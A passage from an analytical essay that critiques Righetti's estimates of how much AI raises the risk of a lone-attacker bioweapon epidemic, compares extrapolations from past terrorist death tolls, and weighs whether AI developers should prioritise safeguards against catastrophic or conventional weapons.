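Righetti regards the rate of attempts as especially hard to estimate. He counts as an attempt at least a month of work towards an epidemic weapon, and he compares four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Attempts per million people a year |
|---|---|
| Past cases of graduates who might have sought an epidemic weapon | about 0.01 |
| Attempts to assassinate American presidents | about 0.1 |
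| People with beliefs that could motivate such an attack, times the share of extremists who turn violent | at least 0.00002 to 0.01 |
| Forecasters' answers for graduates | at most 0.01 to 100 |

His central value for graduates, 0.03, lies between the first two estimates. The first comes from about two cases in 30 years. The second looks much too high. He bases it on about 32 assassination attempts in 400 million person-years, but the United States accumulates that many person-years in little more than a year. It has had roughly 19 billion since the Second World War, the period in which he elsewhere counts 32 plots. That would make the rate about 0.002 per million person-years, some 50 times lower. Unless he counted only a small part of the population, the assassination data support a rate well below the one he chose.

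Another check is to multiply the rates by everyone in each group, including people who would fail, which gives between two and three attempts a year worldwide, nearly all of them hopeless. The public record that Righetti uses contains 13 instances of people pursuing biological agents of any kind between 1993 and 2024, or about one every two and a half years. He thinks the true number could be far higher, because police don't publicise every case. For one poison, public records show about one American incident every three years, while some experts told him they believed more than ten people a year intend to use it. Intelligence agencies could test his assumption better than outsiders could.

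Rates also differ between people within a group. *How big are risks from non-state actors?* compares terrorist attacks per million members of various groups between 2010 and 2019, partly to show how widely rates vary. Righetti, for example, assumes that people with biology doctorates are ten times as likely as other graduates to make an attempt, because they know more about the option and have a better chance of success. Amodei assumes nearly the opposite, that people with the skill seldom have the motive.

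The disagreement affects the estimate of how much AI raises the risk. If people with doctorates were no more likely to try than other graduates, the annual risk without AI would fall from 0.16 to 0.05 per cent, but the risk with AI would fall only from 1.1 to 0.9 per cent. AI would then multiply the risk by 17 instead of seven.

### If intent is ten times rarer

The final risk is proportional to the rate of attempts, so if that rate is ten times lower for every group, the risk is also ten times lower. The table compares this case with Righetti's own results and those of 11 reviewers, six of them subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The ranges are 90 per cent intervals.

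| Estimate | Annual chance of an epidemic without AI | With AI | Expected deaths a year, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02 to 1.4) | 1.05% (0.15 to 12.75) | 2,000 → 14,000 |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01 to 1) | 0.6% (0.1 to 3.3) | 2,000 → 8,000 |
| The six experts | 0.2% (0.01 to 1) | 0.6% (0.08 to 4.3) | 5,000 → 7,000 |
| Righetti's central values with intent ten times rarer | 0.015% | 0.105% | 200 → 1,400 |

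If intent is ten times rarer than Righetti assumes, the risk with AI is lower than his estimate of the risk without it. His range for graduates goes down to a tenth of the central value, so this assumption is not extreme. AI still multiplies the risk by seven, so someone who trusts the rest of the model can be fairly confident about the proportional increase but have little idea of the number of deaths.

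The increase of 12,000 expected deaths a year would equal about $100 billion in damage by the method American agencies use to value lives saved. Righetti concludes that this would count as severe harm under OpenAI's safety framework. The case for that would be much weaker if the increase were a tenth as large, at 1,200 deaths and $10 billion.

The reviewers' agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because they read a draft with Righetti's estimates and reasons before giving their own and may have stayed close to his figures. Their individual answers also varied widely, and in several cases one reviewer's whole range lay above another's.

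The headline figures may also be too low. The 14,000 deaths are the median of simulations that ranged from 1,200 to 305,000. Someone who doesn't know which simulation is closest to the truth should use the mean, which is much higher than the median in a distribution this skewed. If the uncertainty is roughly log-normal, the mean is about four times the median. Using the median can therefore understate the total risk, just as judging the risk by the typical attacker can.

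Righetti also guesses that people without doctorates would make twice as many attempts once AI made success more likely. Without that doubling, the central values give an annual risk with AI of 0.7 per cent instead of 1.1, so nearly half of the increase comes from people's greater willingness to try. Larger changes in both ability and willingness would compound. Expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year if 10 per cent of graduates could do the laboratory work and nothing else changed, and below 33,000 if instead only their rate of attempts rose, to one per million. With both changes, expected deaths would exceed 100,000 a year.

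### What past attacks can predict

A more direct method is to extrapolate from past death tolls. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (Grilo, 2024) summarises an earlier analysis in which Grilo fitted 111 types of statistical distribution to the deaths in terrorist attacks as a fraction of the world's population. He estimated that the annual probability of a terrorist attack causing human extinction was astronomically low.

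Clauset and colleagues fitted a heavy-tailed power law to attacks with at least 12 deaths, of which there were about 14 a year. Even this curve implies an annual probability of only about one in 100 billion for an attack that kills eight billion people. It gives 0.13 per cent for an attack that kills at least 10,000, close to Righetti's 0.15 per cent. The agreement is largely a coincidence, because the curve covers attacks by all terrorists, and hardly any of those attacks were biological.

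The two methods give very different estimates for larger death tolls. The curve puts the annual probability of an attack that kills at least a million people at about one in 430,000. If half of Righetti's epidemics killed that many, the probability would be more than 300 times higher. A bomb kills only people near it, so death tolls from bombings are a poor guide to those from a disease that keeps spreading after the attack.

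The choice of curve changed Clauset and Woodard's estimate threefold even for an attack the size of 11 September, and extinction would kill about three million times as many people. When an extrapolation gives a probability as low as one in 100 billion, the chance that the method is wrong matters more than the result. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the curve does not apply to some new kind of attack, and that the annual risk would then be one in 10,000. That possibility alone adds one in 10 billion to the annual risk, ten times the extrapolated figure.

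The curve would fail in this way if easier technology brings in people who would have rejected every smaller attack, as Jeff Kaufman argues it will in *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks*. Grilo's extrapolation assumes that future attacks will come from a similar mix of people, weapons and defences to past ones. Kaufman assumes that the mix will change, which requires that attacks keep getting easier to carry out, that some people who want extinction act on it, and that defences don't keep up. In a reply under *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks*, Grilo questioned whether attacks will become easier, saying this depends on how quickly society adopts safety measures and how technology shifts the balance between attack and defence. Kallenborn and Ackerman also think existential terrorism is very unlikely in the near to medium term, but mainly because it would take extraordinary ability. Their estimate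 should therefore rise if AI supplies that ability.

Righetti's model falls between the two positions. It uses past cases to help estimate the rate of attempts, but doesn't use past terrorist death tolls to predict the size of an epidemic. If Kaufman is right that some people are waiting until success is possible, the rate could rise by much more than the model's doubling once AI makes success possible. If he is wrong, even a doubling may be too much. Tests of AI models can measure how quickly attacks are becoming easier, but not how many people are waiting.

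### Which safeguards should come first

Uncertainty about attackers' intent matters to AI developers because they must decide which misuse to guard against most. Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues in *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, September 2026) that developers focus too much on CBRN weapons. Terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives, and many attacks fail because of incompetence and poor logistics, which AI can help overcome.

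Brobst compares two pairs of attacks. The Boston Marathon bombing killed five people by his count, while the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168. An attack in San Bernardino killed 14, while the Paris attacks killed 130. He attributes the differences largely to knowledge, planning and logistics. These pairs probably exaggerate how much AI could raise an attack's death toll, because Oklahoma City and Paris are among the deadliest attacks of their kind. The Paris attackers also had advantages that a chatbot can't provide, since they were a team backed by Islamic State, whereas the San Bernardino attackers were a married couple.

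His general point still holds in the example of the 1,000 attackers. If AI raised A's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.8, the 999 ordinary attackers would kill 999 more people on average. Raising C's chance from 0.0001 to 0.01 would add 990 deaths on average. A modest improvement for many attackers can therefore be as harmful as a hundredfold improvement for a single harm maximiser.

Even if the rest of Righetti's model is right, whether epidemics or conventional attacks are the greater danger depends on how often people try to cause epidemics. Terrorists killed 5,582 people in 2025. Nobody has measured how much AI adds to conventional attacks, but if, for illustration, it increased these deaths by half, it would add about 2,800 a year. This is much less than the 12,000 that Righetti estimates for epidemics in his AI scenario, but more than twice the 1,200 that would result if intent were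 ten times rarer.

There are other reasons to put catastrophic weapons first. Righetti points out that most ordinary biological attacks would be too small to matter as much. Reaching 1,000 expected deaths a year would take more than ten attacks that each killed over 100 people, and society would probably respond after the first few. Conventional attacks would also allow a response. If chatbots make bombings deadlier, investigators will find the conversations and developers can tighten their safeguards. An epidemic might come without such warning. At an annual risk of 1.05 per cent, there would be a 90 per cent chance of no epidemic in ten years, so a decade without one would not prove that the safeguards were unnecessary.

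AI may also add less to conventional attacks because people can already carry them out without AI. Righetti chose to study lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to cause an epidemic today, so AI could help them more.

But more work on the larger danger does not always prevent the most harm. Developers have already hired CBRN specialists and paid for outside research, and Brobst finds comparatively little such work on conventional weapons. If the first few safeguards against a threat prevent more harm than later ones, a developer that considers epidemics the greater danger could still do more good by hiring its first expert on explosives than its twentieth on viruses. This is a better argument for doing more work on conventional threats than for giving them "a similar level of importance", as Brobst asks.

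He wants developers to hire experts on terrorism and conventional weapons, weigh the probability of each threat as well as its size, and help police and intelligence agencies find suspicious accounts even when no single request breaks the rules. He also wants models to refuse more requests for help with weapons manuals and replacement parts, even when the information is already public. These refusals would affect many legitimate users, such as soldiers, historians and engineers, who ask similar questions. Reporting accounts would also give the authorities information about people who have broken no rule.

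Putting catastrophic weapons first leads to narrower but stricter safeguards. A developer would test each model for a few dangerous abilities before release, filter requests on those subjects even if this somewhat hinders legitimate biologists, and limit the most capable versions to approved users. Righetti favours such targeted measures because he thinks the risk warrants action but does not justify losing AI's benefits to medicine.

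Some measures help against both threats. Someone who asks about explosives today may have asked about a biological weapon last month, so a team that reviews suspicious accounts can catch either kind of attacker. But monitoring has limits. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, spending more on detection leads an attacker with a fixed amount of effort to shift it towards methods that detection can't cover. A careful attacker who expects a company to report him could switch to an AI model on his own computer.

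Safeguards outside AI models do not depend on which model the attacker uses. Kaufman's list includes early detection of new diseases, better protective equipment and faster evaluation of vaccines. In Righetti's model, these would reduce the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, or the number of people it kills, however often attacks are attempted. They would also help against natural epidemics, so they would keep much of their value even if nobody ever attempted an attack.
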